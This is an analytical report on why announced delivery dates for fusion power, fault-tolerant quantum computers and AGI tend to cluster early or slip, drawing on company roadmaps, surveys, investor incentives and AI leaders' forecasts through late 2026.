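CFS has missed dates too. In 2021, it was aiming to finish SPARC in 2025. At the end of August 2026, it expected to start operating the machine "in coming months", so it was at least eight months late. CFS will begin with low-power tests and work up to a Q above 1. The designers are aiming for a Q above 10, so SPARC could fall well short of that target and still exceed 1.

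CFS plans to supply electricity from ARC, a power plant it intends to build near Richmond, Virginia, and run from the early 2030s. Google agreed in June 2025 to buy some of the power. SPARC itself will not supply electricity. Its published physics gives outsiders a good basis for judging whether it will reach net energy gain, but a poorer one for judging when ARC will run. ARC's date also depends on making tritium and on materials that last, and SPARC will not test either as a power plant would.

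### Why a company without revenue needs a date

Investors care about the date because money that arrives later is worth less to them. Suppose a fusion company has a 25% chance of success and would then be worth $20 billion, and investors want a return of 20% a year. If success is seven years away, the company is worth 0.25 × $20 billion / 1.2⁷ today, or about $1.4 billion. If success is 15 years away, the company is worth about $320 million. The extra eight years remove more than three-quarters of its value, even though the technology and the chance of success are the same.

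If a fusion company gives no date, investors may assume a late one. Venture capital funds also usually have to return money to their own backers after about ten years, so a plant in 2045 is of little use to them. The Fusion Industry Association referred to this openly in 2024, when it praised fusion's potential to transform energy "on a timescale that is relevant to investors."

Climate targets are also a reason to want fusion in the 2030s. Melanie Windridge, then the association's communications director, told Physics World in 2021 that fusion would have to produce its first electricity in that decade to have a meaningful effect on those targets. This need has no bearing on whether engineers can deliver fusion by then. If companies plan backward from the date that investors and governments need, they will all arrive at similar dates without a shared technical advance.

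Many of the dates also depend on money that the companies do not yet have. In 2025, the median company that answered thought it needed about $700 million more to build its first plant. A chief executive who says "2032" may mean "2032 if you fund us now". That can be honest, but other people tend to drop the condition when they repeat the date.

### How honest dates become too early

Investors can also make an industry's dates too early just by choosing whom to fund. Suppose 20 teams each honestly estimate when they could deliver power. Their estimates follow a bell curve centered on 2045, with a standard deviation of 8 years, so about two-thirds should fall between 2037 and 2053. Any one team has a 3% chance of naming a date before 2030, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

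On average, the earliest of 20 such estimates is 1.87 standard deviations before the center, and 2045 − 1.87 × 8 is about 2030. The more teams there are, the earlier this date becomes:

| Number of teams | Earliest estimate, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 |
| 5 | 2036 |
| 20 | 2030 |
| 50 | 2027 |

If investors fund the five most optimistic of the 20 teams, those teams' dates will typically be around 2030, 2034, 2036, 2038 and 2039. The public then hears five well-funded companies promise fusion in the 2030s, without any of them having lied or copied another, although the average team expects 2045.

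How wrong these dates are depends on why the teams disagree. If some designs really are quicker to build, the team that says 2030 may be right. If every design will take until 2045 and the teams merely make different mistakes, that team will be 15 years late. Between these extremes, and assuming that the teams are right on average, the best estimate is

expected date = 2045 + *r* × (announced date − 2045)

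where *r* is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences between projects. If *r* is one half, a team that announces 2030 should deliver in about 2037 or 2038. Economists know a similar effect in auctions as the winner's curse: the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

Real investors do choose among many teams, and more than 50 companies were competing for money in June 2026. That month, Stanciuc pointed out in *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026) that none of the companies had yet shown it could generate energy on a commercial scale. Helion fits the example well, and Neuhauser thinks its bold claims helped it raise $1.5 billion. CFS fits less well. It has raised more money with a later delivery date, so investors evidently consider more than the date.

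Founders are also self-selected, because someone who expects fusion to take until 2060 is unlikely to start a fusion company. This probably biases the association's surveys toward early dates, even though they include companies with little funding. The surveys also lose the dates of companies that fail. Three companies withdrew in the year before the latest survey, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026), and the totals no longer include their dates.

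### A slower timetable, and the companies' reply

Scientists in public laboratories tend to expect a longer wait. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the *Financial Times* he was "confident" that by the late 2030s a pilot plant could make more electricity than it uses, TechSpot reports. He thought early plants would then need about ten years of testing, and that a commercial reactor was more likely around mid-century. Britain's public program has a similar schedule and plans a prototype plant, STEP, for the 2040s.

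Cowley and the companies disagree more about when commercial plants will arrive than about the first pilot plant. In his 2023 slides, Holland projected that pilot plants would be running in the early 2030s and that commercial fusion would be spreading rapidly by the mid-2030s. Cowley puts the pilot plant perhaps five years later than Holland does, but the commercial plant about 15 years later, mostly because he allows a decade for testing. Mohamed Abdou, a retired UCLA engineering professor, says one reason testing could be slow is that a failure inside the reactor chamber could force a complete shutdown and months of repairs.

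Public scientists are not neutral either, because their laboratories rely on long government programs. But their funding depends less on promising revenue soon, so it counts in fusion's favor that a public scientist like Cowley expects net electricity by the late 2030s.

The companies know that people have been promising fusion since the 1960s. In its 2024 report, the Fusion Industry Association blamed the earlier delays on the difficulty of the problem and, "even more importantly", on governments that never provided the money they had promised. It argued that new superconductors now allow stronger magnets, faster computers allow better models of the fuel, and private investors have brought money and urgency.

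The case for magnets is the strongest, because CFS has built and tested them. But better magnets mainly help companies that confine their fuel with magnetic fields, and these were 48% of the companies in the 2026 survey, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Another 21% compress the fuel quickly, usually with lasers, and have to solve different problems. Better magnets therefore cannot explain why companies with such different machines name the same decade. Better computers might explain it, since all the companies can use them, but so could investors who all want results in about ten years.

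In 2024, the association warned that companies would miss their targets if they continued to raise only $1 billion a year. They raised $2.6 billion the next year and $4.5 billion the year after. If a lack of money had been the main obstacle, expected dates should have become earlier, or at least stayed the same. Instead, the share of companies expecting a first plant by 2040 fell from 89% to 84% and then, with the change of wording, to 71%. The median company's estimate of the money it still needed rose from about $700 million to $1.2 billion. This suggests that some companies found the work harder or more expensive as they progressed, though the evidence is weak because more companies were answering by then.

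In *Betting on Fusion*, Holland answers skeptics by arguing that the industry does not need every company to succeed. He writes that companies have "enough shots on goal that some will succeed and some will fail", and he expects several technologies to be proven within a decade. If 20 companies each had an independent 5% chance of delivering power by a certain date, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would succeed.

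But many of the companies must solve the same problems. In the 2026 survey, they named materials that can withstand neutrons, power efficiency and the supply of tritium as the main long-term challenges. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one such problem stops every company, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance of succeeding. Each company's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 44%. Adding more companies cannot raise that chance above 50%, but it does make it more likely that someone will announce a very early date.

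## Quantum computing: company roadmaps that converge on 2029

Several companies expect to build a fault-tolerant quantum computer in or around 2029. Many of them publish roadmaps, but forecasters can use these to check progress only if the companies don't redefine the steps. IBM has published roadmaps since 2020 and has changed some of its steps considerably.

### Why qubits need correcting

In November 2025, IBM (2025) reported that its best Heron processor has 176 pairs of qubits that can interact. In 57 of those pairs, fewer than one operation in 1,000 failed. If every operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, a calculation of 5,000 operations has less than a 1% chance of finishing without an error. IBM wants Starling, its planned fault-tolerant machine, to run 100 million operations, which requires an error rate of roughly 1 in 100 million.

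An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, because at least two copies must be wrong at once. A quantum computer cannot copy an unknown qubit, and measuring one directly can destroy the information in it. Instead, it spreads the information in a logical qubit over many physical ones and repeatedly checks groups of them for consistency. A conventional program called a decoder uses these checks to work out which errors probably occurred.

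Extra qubits help only if each one is reliable enough. If each copy in the voting example were wrong 60% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 65% of the time. Quantum codes have a similar threshold. The surface code, the most thoroughly studied of them, has a threshold error rate of around 1%. Below the threshold, the logical error rate falls exponentially as the code gets larger.

A fault-tolerant computer also has to calculate with its logical qubits while it corrects their errors, and its decoder has to process error data as fast as it arrives. Some logical qubits in company announcements can only store information, so a count of logical qubits means little without their error rates and the operations they can perform.

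### Six companies' dates

| Company | First target | Later targets |
|---|---|---|
| Google | May 2021: a useful, error-corrected computer by 2029 | February 2025: first practical applications within five years |
| IBM | December 2023: Starling, with 200 logical qubits, by 2029 | Same date in June 2025 and October 2026 |
| Quantinuum | September 2024: a fully fault-tolerant computer by 2030 | 2025: by 2029 |
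| IonQ | December 2020: 1,024 "algorithmic qubits" by 2028 | June 2025: 800 logical qubits by 2027 and 80,000 by 2030 |
| PsiQuantum | 2021: a commercial computer by 2025 | April 2024: a computer in Brisbane by the end of 2027 |
| QuEra | January 2024: 100 logical qubits in 2026 | 2026: a fault-tolerant computer within two years |

Only Google, IBM and Quantinuum have named 2029. The other companies' dates run from 2027 to 2030, and the planned machines differ at least as much as IBM's and IonQ's do.

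The companies also announced their 2029 targets over a longer period than the press coverage of June 2025 suggested. Google named 2029 in 2021, and IBM had given that date for Starling 18 months before it presented its detailed plan in June 2025.

Some companies have become more optimistic and others less. Quantinuum brought its date forward by a year, while PsiQuantum's slipped by at least two. It is hard to say which way IonQ has moved, because it changed the unit it uses for its targets. An algorithmic qubit is IonQ's own measure of how large a program its machine can run well, and there is no fixed rate for converting it to logical qubits. QuEra's two targets are hard to compare for the same reason.

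### How Kookaburra changed

IBM has a reputation for meeting its targets. In May 2022, SiliconANGLE (2022) wrote that the company had delivered everything on its original roadmap, although two processors on it were not due yet. In October 2026, IBM said its progress toward Starling had "remained on course".

IBM met the early targets on its 2020 roadmap, unveiling processors with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023. IBM (2022) said that in 2025 it would introduce Kookaburra, a processor with 1,386 qubits on several chips, and link three of them into a 4,158-qubit system for its users. insideHPC's *IBM Quantum Promises 4,000-Qubit Processor in 2025, Envisions ‘Quantum-Centric Supercomputing’* (2022) said IBM had "upped the ante", since the new goal was nearly four times the size of the largest processor on its previous roadmap.

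IBM did not build that system. Instead, it kept the name and changed what the name referred to:

| Roadmap | Expected | What Kookaburra would be |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2025 | A 1,386-qubit processor, with three linked into a 4,158-qubit system |
| 2024 | 2025–2026 | A "concept" for error correction that needs links between distant qubits on one chip |
| 2025 | 2026 | One module of Starling, joining a logical processing unit to quantum memory |

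Kookaburra's listed date slipped by one year, but the project also changed from a large system for customers to a small test of error correction, which a comparison of names and years alone would miss. According to IBM's *Development & Innovation Roadmap* (2024), the company added a separate roadmap for internal prototypes in 2023. Kookaburra moved to it from the product roadmap.

Flamingo, the step before Kookaburra, changed in a similar way. The 2022 plan was to link at least three Flamingo processors into a 1,386-qubit system in 2024. The 2024 roadmap lists Flamingo among that year's accomplishments, but describes it as a demonstration of the couplers that connect chips.

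IBM had a good technical reason for the change. In its June 2025 plan, IBM argued that earlier codes would need an unfeasible number of physical qubits to produce enough logical ones. Its researchers published the codes behind the Starling plan only after the 2022 roadmap. They calculated that one of these codes could preserve 12 logical qubits for nearly a million rounds of checks using 288 physical qubits, assuming an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The surface code would need almost 3,000 physical qubits to do the same.

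At those rates, 4,158 physical qubits could store about 17 logical qubits with the surface code and about 170 with the new one, not counting any extra hardware for computation. But the new code needs connections between qubits that are far apart on the chip, which the original Kookaburra was not going to have, so it made sense for IBM to work on those connections before adding thousands more qubits.

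The change may therefore have made a fault-tolerant computer in 2029 more likely, even though IBM missed its 2025 target. A forecaster building a base rate should still count the original Kookaburra as a miss, because anyone who planned to use 4,158 qubits in 2025 couldn't. IBM made this easy to check by leaving the 2022 announcement online, with a note that it changed the roadmap as it learned more about what error correction required. Helion, by contrast, removed its old prediction from its website.

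IBM has since changed its plan for 2027 too. IBM's *Quantum roadmap* (2025) described up to nine linked modules of 120 qubits each, or 1,080 in all, running 10,000 operations. In November 2026, Dotson reported in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations* that IBM would instead link two 520-qubit processors, for a total of 1,040. The new design still meets the goal of "1000+ qubits" in the roadmap's summary, and fewer links may mean fewer errors, but it has only a quarter as many qubits as the system IBM had promised for 2025.

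Even the size depends on which components IBM counts. Each of these processors will have 2,034 quantum components, including the couplers between qubits and the parts that reset the qubits. Two processors will have 4,068 components, close to the old target of 4,158, but only about a quarter of them are qubits that a user can program.

The roadmap's wording for 2026 was also flexible, calling for a Nighthawk processor with "up to" three 120-qubit modules, running 7,500 operations. In September IBM introduced a version that runs more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits. IBM also connected two older Nighthawks in a demonstration where 99.4% of transfers between the chips were accurate. The target is 99.9%, so the error rate still has to fall to about a sixth of its current level.

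IBM has beaten some of its own dates. In 2025 it announced a decoder that processes a round of checks in under 480 nanoseconds, about ten times faster than before and, according to Tom's Hardware, a year ahead of schedule. It also aimed to show quantum advantage, a calculation that conventional computers cannot match in practice, by the end of 2026. In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that they had finished such a calculation in about 15 minutes using 70 logical qubits. *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026) describes the goal as "generally accepted as met".

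Comparing those 70 logical qubits with Starling's 200 overstates IBM's progress, because Starling's must survive 100 million operations, and going from storing information to calculating reliably may be harder than adding qubits. It will be harder to tell whether IBM has met its next goal, "industry impact" by 2028, because IBM made it conditional on help from researchers and businesses, and people can easily disagree about what counts as impact.

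### Four announcements in seven months

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM made major quantum computing announcements between December 2024 and June 2025. The evidence behind these announcements varied a great deal, although together they look like a burst of progress toward the same machine.

| Company and announcement | Published result | Disputed claim or projection |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Willow, December 9 | Larger codes made fewer errors | A conventional supercomputer would need 10 septillion years for a benchmark task |
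| Microsoft, Majorana 1, February 19 | A fast measurement of an electronic state in a tiny wire device | The chip contains topological qubits and can scale to a million |
| Amazon, Ocelot, February 27 | Error correction with qubits that resist one kind of error | The approach could cut the cost of error correction by up to 90% |
| IBM, Starling, June 10 | Two papers on the design | A working machine by 2029 |

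Google had the most important result. It stored a logical qubit in surface codes of three sizes, using grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 data qubits, plus other qubits to check for errors. Each increase in size reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. With the largest grid, the error rate was 0.143% per round of checks, and the logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. This was strong evidence that the hardware's error rate was below the threshold under which adding qubits reduces logical errors.

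To reach one error per million rounds, Google would still have to reduce the error rate by a factor of about 1,430. If each increase in grid size kept dividing the rate by 2.14, this would take ten more increases. The grid would then be 27 by 27, and one logical qubit would need 1,457 physical ones. Two hundred logical qubits would need about 290,000, while Willow had 105. Better physical qubits or better error-correcting codes would reduce the number needed.

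Willow's benchmark got more attention. Google said the chip took less than five minutes to do a task that would take one of the fastest supercomputers 10 septillion years. The task has no known practical use, and the comparison depends on the best known method for doing it on a conventional computer. In 2019 Google made a similar claim about a task it said would take a supercomputer 10,000 years, but by 2022 researchers in China had done that task in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors.

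Microsoft's announcement was the most controversial. The company said it had made topological qubits, which would store information in a collective state of electrons that is protected from many errors. This could greatly reduce the need for error correction, and Microsoft said it would build a fault-tolerant prototype in "years, not decades". *Nature* published the company's measurement, but its editors noted in the peer-review file that the results were not evidence that the necessary states existed in the device. Microsoft said it had collected better data since submitting the paper. Some physicists, including Henry Legg, argued that the company's test for these states was unreliable. Microsoft-backed researchers had already retracted a 2018 paper on the same states.

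Amazon's experiment worked, but going from three of its special qubits to five only reduced the error rate per round from 1.75% to 1.65%. The company expected the approach to bring a practical quantum computer up to five years closer, but it did not say when it had previously expected one, so nobody can check the prediction.

The three announcements probably came in the same winter because of how companies and journals schedule publication. Microsoft had posted a version of its paper online in January 2024, Google in August and Amazon in September. Specialists could therefore read all three papers months before the announcements. A forecaster who had already updated on the papers should not have updated again on the press releases.

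Investors paid more attention to the announcements. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 5% the day after the Willow announcement. Shares in smaller quantum companies had already been rising for weeks. Over 2024, IonQ's more than tripled and Rigetti's rose about fifteenfold, mostly in the last six weeks of the year.

In January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that very useful quantum computers were 15 to 30 years away. The next day IonQ fell 39%, Rigetti 45% and D-Wave 36%, although none had reported a technical setback. A delay of about 2.7 years would justify a 39% fall for investors who want a return of 20% a year. Huang said in March that he had been wrong. Share prices that respond so strongly to one person's guess are a poor guide to when the technology will arrive. They also give quantum companies the same reason as fusion start-ups to name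 an early date.

### What DARPA checks

DARPA, the American military research agency, tests such claims through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative. The program began in July 2024 to find out whether anyone could build a useful quantum computer much sooner than conventionally predicted (DARPA, 2025). It set a deadline of 2033 and counts a machine as useful if its calculations are worth more than the machine costs.

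| Stage | What the company does | Maximum award | Companies in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Describes a complete design and gives evidence that it is feasible | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
| B | Sets out a research plan, its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Works with government experts to test whether the machine can be built as designed and operated as intended | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

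Stage A takes six months, according to DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026). Stages A and B deal mostly with plans, while in Stage C experts test hardware. DARPA chose nearly 20 companies for Stage A in April 2025, and 11 had reached Stage B by November, according to Washington Technology's *11 companies move to second stage of DARPA’s Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025). Four more companies entered Stage C in October 2026: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ.

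A company's stage is a poor measure of how far ahead its technology is. Google was still in Stage A that month despite Willow, but it had joined only in September 2025, several months after most of the others. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final stage through an earlier pilot program, as DARPA's *Stage B Selection* explains. DARPA also says a company that finishes one stage drops off the list until it signs a contract for the next.

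Entering Stage C means that a company persuaded experts its plan was worth testing, not that its machine works. Passing the tests would be much stronger evidence. Microsoft's place in Stage C does not settle the dispute over its qubits. The money also makes participation a weaker sign of confidence. *PsiQuantum, DARPA Sign $125M QBI Agreement* (Bennet, 2026) reports one such award, and a company with private doubts about its design might accept close scrutiny for $125 million.

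DARPA's main finding so far is an estimate that at least one company is more likely than not to build a useful quantum computer by 2033. Micah Stoutimore, the program's managing director, said in October 2026 that "we increasingly expect" this to happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*).

This is good evidence, since the agency's experts have studied more than 20 companies and do not sell quantum computers. But the estimate is weak evidence about any one company. DARPA reasons that the obstacles differ between companies and technologies, so one failure need not mean that the others will fail. If the six companies in Stage C had independent chances, an 11% chance of success for each would make it more likely than not that at least one would succeed. DARPA could therefore be right even if it expected each company, taken alone, to fail.

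The companies' chances of success are partly linked, because they all need customers with valuable problems that a quantum computer solves better than a conventional one. If few such problems exist, several companies could build fault-tolerant machines and none would meet DARPA's definition of useful. Vellante thinks an impact on industry is still years away.

The companies could also meet the deadline even if they are wrong about 2029. On IBM's own schedule, Starling is a step toward Blue Jay, a machine planned for 2033 that would have 2,000 logical qubits and run a billion operations. IBM could deliver Starling on time in 2029 and still not have a computer worth more than it costs until several years later.

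### Shared progress or a popular year

Companies had good reasons to become more optimistic about fault tolerance between 2023 and 2025. In December 2023, a Harvard-led team that included QuEra researchers reported calculations with up to 48 logical qubits, and a year later Google published its threshold result. Theoretical estimates of the hardware required also fell. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a widely used form of encryption would take 20 million physical qubits. In May 2025 Gidney, who works at Google, lowered the estimate to less than a million.

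Companies with different hardware could all use some of this work, because error-correcting codes are mathematics. IBM's new codes need links between distant qubits, which are difficult to build on a chip. IonQ and Quantinuum use charged atoms as qubits, and QuEra uses neutral atoms. In all three companies' machines, the atoms can be moved next to each other, so the codes may help some of IBM's competitors at least as much as IBM.

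The timing fits this explanation fairly well for IBM, QuEra and Quantinuum, which published their first dates in the table between December 2023 and September 2024. It does not fit Google, which chose 2029 in 2021, before any of these results. Google described its goal as a computer "within the decade", so 2029 may originally have just meant the end of the decade.

Progress in error correction also does not explain why such different machines should be ready at almost the same time. IBM has to connect and cool many chips, PsiQuantum has to stop losing photons, and companies that trap atoms have to control them quickly with lasers. If each company's engineers had based their date only on their own remaining work, the dates would probably be further apart. Once Google and IBM had named 2029, a competitor that said 2036 would have looked slow to customers and investors. An information cascade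 is also possible, though when a company publishes its design, outsiders can judge more than the year it chose.

DARPA may have strengthened this pressure. A company that expected to finish in 2040 would be a poor candidate for a program about 2033, so the companies that take part are likely to have earlier dates. But the program cannot have caused Google or IBM to choose 2029, since both did so before it began.

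Most likely, technical progress made it reasonable for companies to publish a date for fault tolerance, and competition and a preference for round numbers then pulled the dates toward the end of the decade. The progress should make a forecaster more optimistic, but the agreement on 2029 adds little further reason for optimism.

IBM's intermediate steps will provide a better test. IBM (2026) announced in August that it had joined two cooling modules of the kind it needs to link hundreds of chips. Its roadmap schedules Cockatoo, which should connect two error-corrected modules, for 2027. If Cockatoo is a year late and IBM still promises Starling for 2029, it will need to explain how it will make up the delay.

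## AI company leaders' dates for general AI

The heads of AI companies have named dates for AGI without agreeing on what it is, which makes it harder to compare their forecasts or to tell when one has come true. By contrast, IBM has said how many logical qubits its Starling quantum computer will have and how many operations it should run.

In January 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all sounded more optimistic than they had a few months earlier.

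### The statements of January 2025

| Speaker | Wording | Goal | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 5 | "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" | AI "generally smarter than humans" | None |
| Amodei, at Davos | "next two or three years" | AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | 2027 to January 2028 |
| Hassabis, January 23 | "probably three to five years away" | AI with all the cognitive abilities of humans | 2028 to January 2030 |

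Altman made his statement in a blog post. VentureBeat (2025) noted that he did not say in the post when AGI would arrive. Browne (2025) quoted Amodei in *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*, and Hassabis spoke to Kantrowitz (2025) for *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*.

Only Hassabis gave a clearly shorter wait than before. In the autumn of 2024 he said AGI might come in as little as ten years. Amodei's date had hardly changed. In October 2024 he wrote that AI of this kind could arrive as early as 2026 but might take "much longer", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible*. By January he was pointing to 2027 and said he was more confident than ever.

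Altman had also said something similar in late 2024, when he remarked of building AGI, "We basically know what to go do," according to a list of such forecasts compiled by the researcher Lockwood. By March 2025, Hassabis was again saying five to ten years, Browne reported. So in the apparent joint change, two leaders had grown more confident and the third, Hassabis, had shortened his estimate for about two months.

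### Why the leaders became more confident

The best technical explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning. They give a language model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long chains of reasoning, and adjust it to produce more of the chains that end in the right answer. OpenAI's first such model, o1, scored about 70% on a set of PhD-level science questions, roughly the same as people with PhDs in the subject. In December 2024 OpenAI published results for its successor, o3, which scored higher than those experts and solved about a quarter of a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved almost none of them.

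Altman's post came about two weeks later and mentioned "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning", as *Sam Altman reaffirms OpenAI’s work towards superintelligence* (2025) records. The timing fits Altman well but Amodei less well, because Amodei had published his date before o3 existed. He bases his forecasts on a longer trend, the steady improvement of AI systems as developers use more computing power and data. The new models could explain why he became more confident, but not why he chose 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave his estimate of three to five years in an interview in which he also named reasoning as one of the things AI systems still lacked.

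OpenAI and Anthropic also needed investors, which may explain why company leaders stated their optimism so publicly. But the two companies had needed investors for years, so that need alone cannot explain why the leaders changed their tone in one particular winter. Hassabis had less need of investors because Google pays for DeepMind's work.

Amodei also had a policy reason to mention an early date. A new American president took office on January 20, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that month. Amodei repeated his forecast of 2026 or 2027 in an essay arguing for limits on AI chip exports to China, and such limits seem more urgent if powerful AI is close. But he had given nearly the same date in October, before the election and the release of DeepSeek's model, in an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. The policy debate may have led him to repeat the date, but he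 had not invented it for that purpose.

The leaders may also have influenced each other. Hassabis spoke 18 days after Altman's post, at about the same time as Amodei, and journalists were asking all of them the same question. If Hassabis was following his competitors, though, he had stopped by March.

The order of events therefore does not point to a single cause for all three. A forecaster who had already looked at the results from o1 and o3 had little reason to revise their forecast again because of the leaders' remarks.

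### Statements in late 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, quoted this alongside the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, but Brockman said he personally thought "we're there", according to Horne (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*.

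When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached consequences to reaching AGI, so declaring it would have been a serious step for both companies. By September 2026 Brockman could declare it without those consequences, which made a declaration weaker evidence that AGI had arrived. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

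Seven weeks later, Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI was still two to three years away. He was using the same definition as in January 2025, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis also proposed an "Einstein test". He had described it to Kantrowitz in 2025 as a test of whether a system could come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. Astra could belong to Brockman's "AGI era" and still fall well short of Hassabis's standard.

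Statements like these would be easier to score if they included probabilities. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 65% chance scores (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12, if it happens and 0.65², or about 0.42, if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 either way. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Scoring these forecasts would also still require someone to decide whether AGI has arrived.

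### Whether the dates recede

Skeptics often complain that AGI is always the same number of years away. To test this, a forecaster can divide the change in a speaker's predicted date by the time between the two predictions. The result is 0 if the date hasn't changed, 1 if it has moved a year later for every year that has passed, and negative if it has moved earlier.

Tesla's promises are an example of a receding date. In October 2016 the company promised a driverless trip across America by the end of 2017. In spring 2019 Musk promised that in 2020 there would be a million cars that could drive without anyone paying attention. These are different goals, but the promised date for a Tesla that needed no driver slipped by three years over two and a half years, or 1.2 years for each year that passed.

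Hassabis is the easiest AI leader to test, because he has kept his definition and often gives a range of years.

| When he spoke | Years to wait | Middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3–5 | January 2029 |
| March 2025 | 5–10 | September 2032 |
| January 2026 | 5–10 | July 2033 |
| June 2026 | 3–5 | June 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2–3 | April 2029 |

The January 2026 figure comes from Fortune (2026), and those for June and October from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026).

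From March 2025 to January 2026, Hassabis's date moved later by exactly one month per month, a rate of 1, which would have given a skeptic a good case. From March 2025 to October 2026, the rate was about −2.2, meaning the date moved earlier, which would suit someone who thinks AGI is approaching quickly. Over the whole period, from January 2025 to October 2026, the rate was 0.14, because the date moved only three months later in 21 months.

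澎湃新闻 called the October forecast his most urgent so far. It did leave the fewest years to wait, but its date is almost the same as that of his January 2025 forecast. Between the two, the middle of his range moved four and a half years later and then back. A change of a year or two between interviews is therefore weak evidence that he has learned something new, although three successive cuts to his forecast in 2026 are harder to dismiss.

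Amodei's record is mixed. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", and said he had written the same thing in his October 2024 essay. Over those 15 months, his earliest possible date moved from 2026 to 2027, or about 0.8 years for each year that passed. The date he expects has moved less. In January 2025 he thought two or three years was likely, and a year later he saw a "very strong chance" of powerful AI within the next few years.

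Some critics cite an earlier forecast, from August 2023, when Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years an AI system might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour. In early 2025 he again said two or three years. His defenders are right that the two forecasts should be scored separately, because sounding educated for an hour is much easier than doing a Nobel laureate's work. When Patel interviewed him again in 2026, Amodei said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is large for a forecast that powerful AI may be one or two years away, though it is small for a decade-long trend.

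Altman's January 2025 post gave no year for AGI, so there is no date to test. But OpenAI has set dates for automating its own research, and between October 2025 and September 2026 it kept the later date at March 2028.

### Claims that have come due

Leaders have also made narrower claims with closer dates, and the best-known of these failed. The following table also includes claims that came true, because a success rate cannot be calculated from failures alone. The strict column shows whether each claim was true by its date. The loose column also counts claims that came true at one leading AI company within a year of their dates.

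| Claim | Due | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: AI could seem like a well-educated person for an hour | August 2026 | Met | Met |
| Hassabis, January 2025: nobody would reach AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Met | Met |
| Zuckerberg, January 2025: AI could do a mid-level engineer's work | End of 2025 | Missed | Met |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents could "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Missed | Met |
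| Amodei, March 2025: AI would write 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | Met |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI might write "essentially all" code | March 2026 | Missed | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025: models might need stricter protections against weapons misuse | End of 2025 | Met | Met |
| Altman, May 2025: AI would make or assist scientific discoveries | End of 2026 | Met | Met |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI "research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by its own measure | Met |

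Five of the nine claims came true on the strict reading, while on the loose reading eight did and one is still open. These figures don't give a general success rate, because nobody has a complete list of the leaders' predictions and the successes were mostly easier than the failures. Hassabis, for example, predicted only that something would not happen, and several claims were worded with "may" or "could", which makes them hard to prove wrong.

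#### How much of the code AI writes

Amodei made his best-known prediction on March 10, 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all code, and by that standard he was clearly wrong. OpenAI reports that even its own median researcher used coding agents, programs that write and run code by themselves, "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026, so it is hard to believe that AI was writing 90% of the world's code several months earlier.

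If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, he was nearly right. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for the company's products. That was four and a half months after his deadline, though Anthropic may have reached the figure earlier. Amodei wrote that month that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI, which is close to "essentially all", but only for some engineers.

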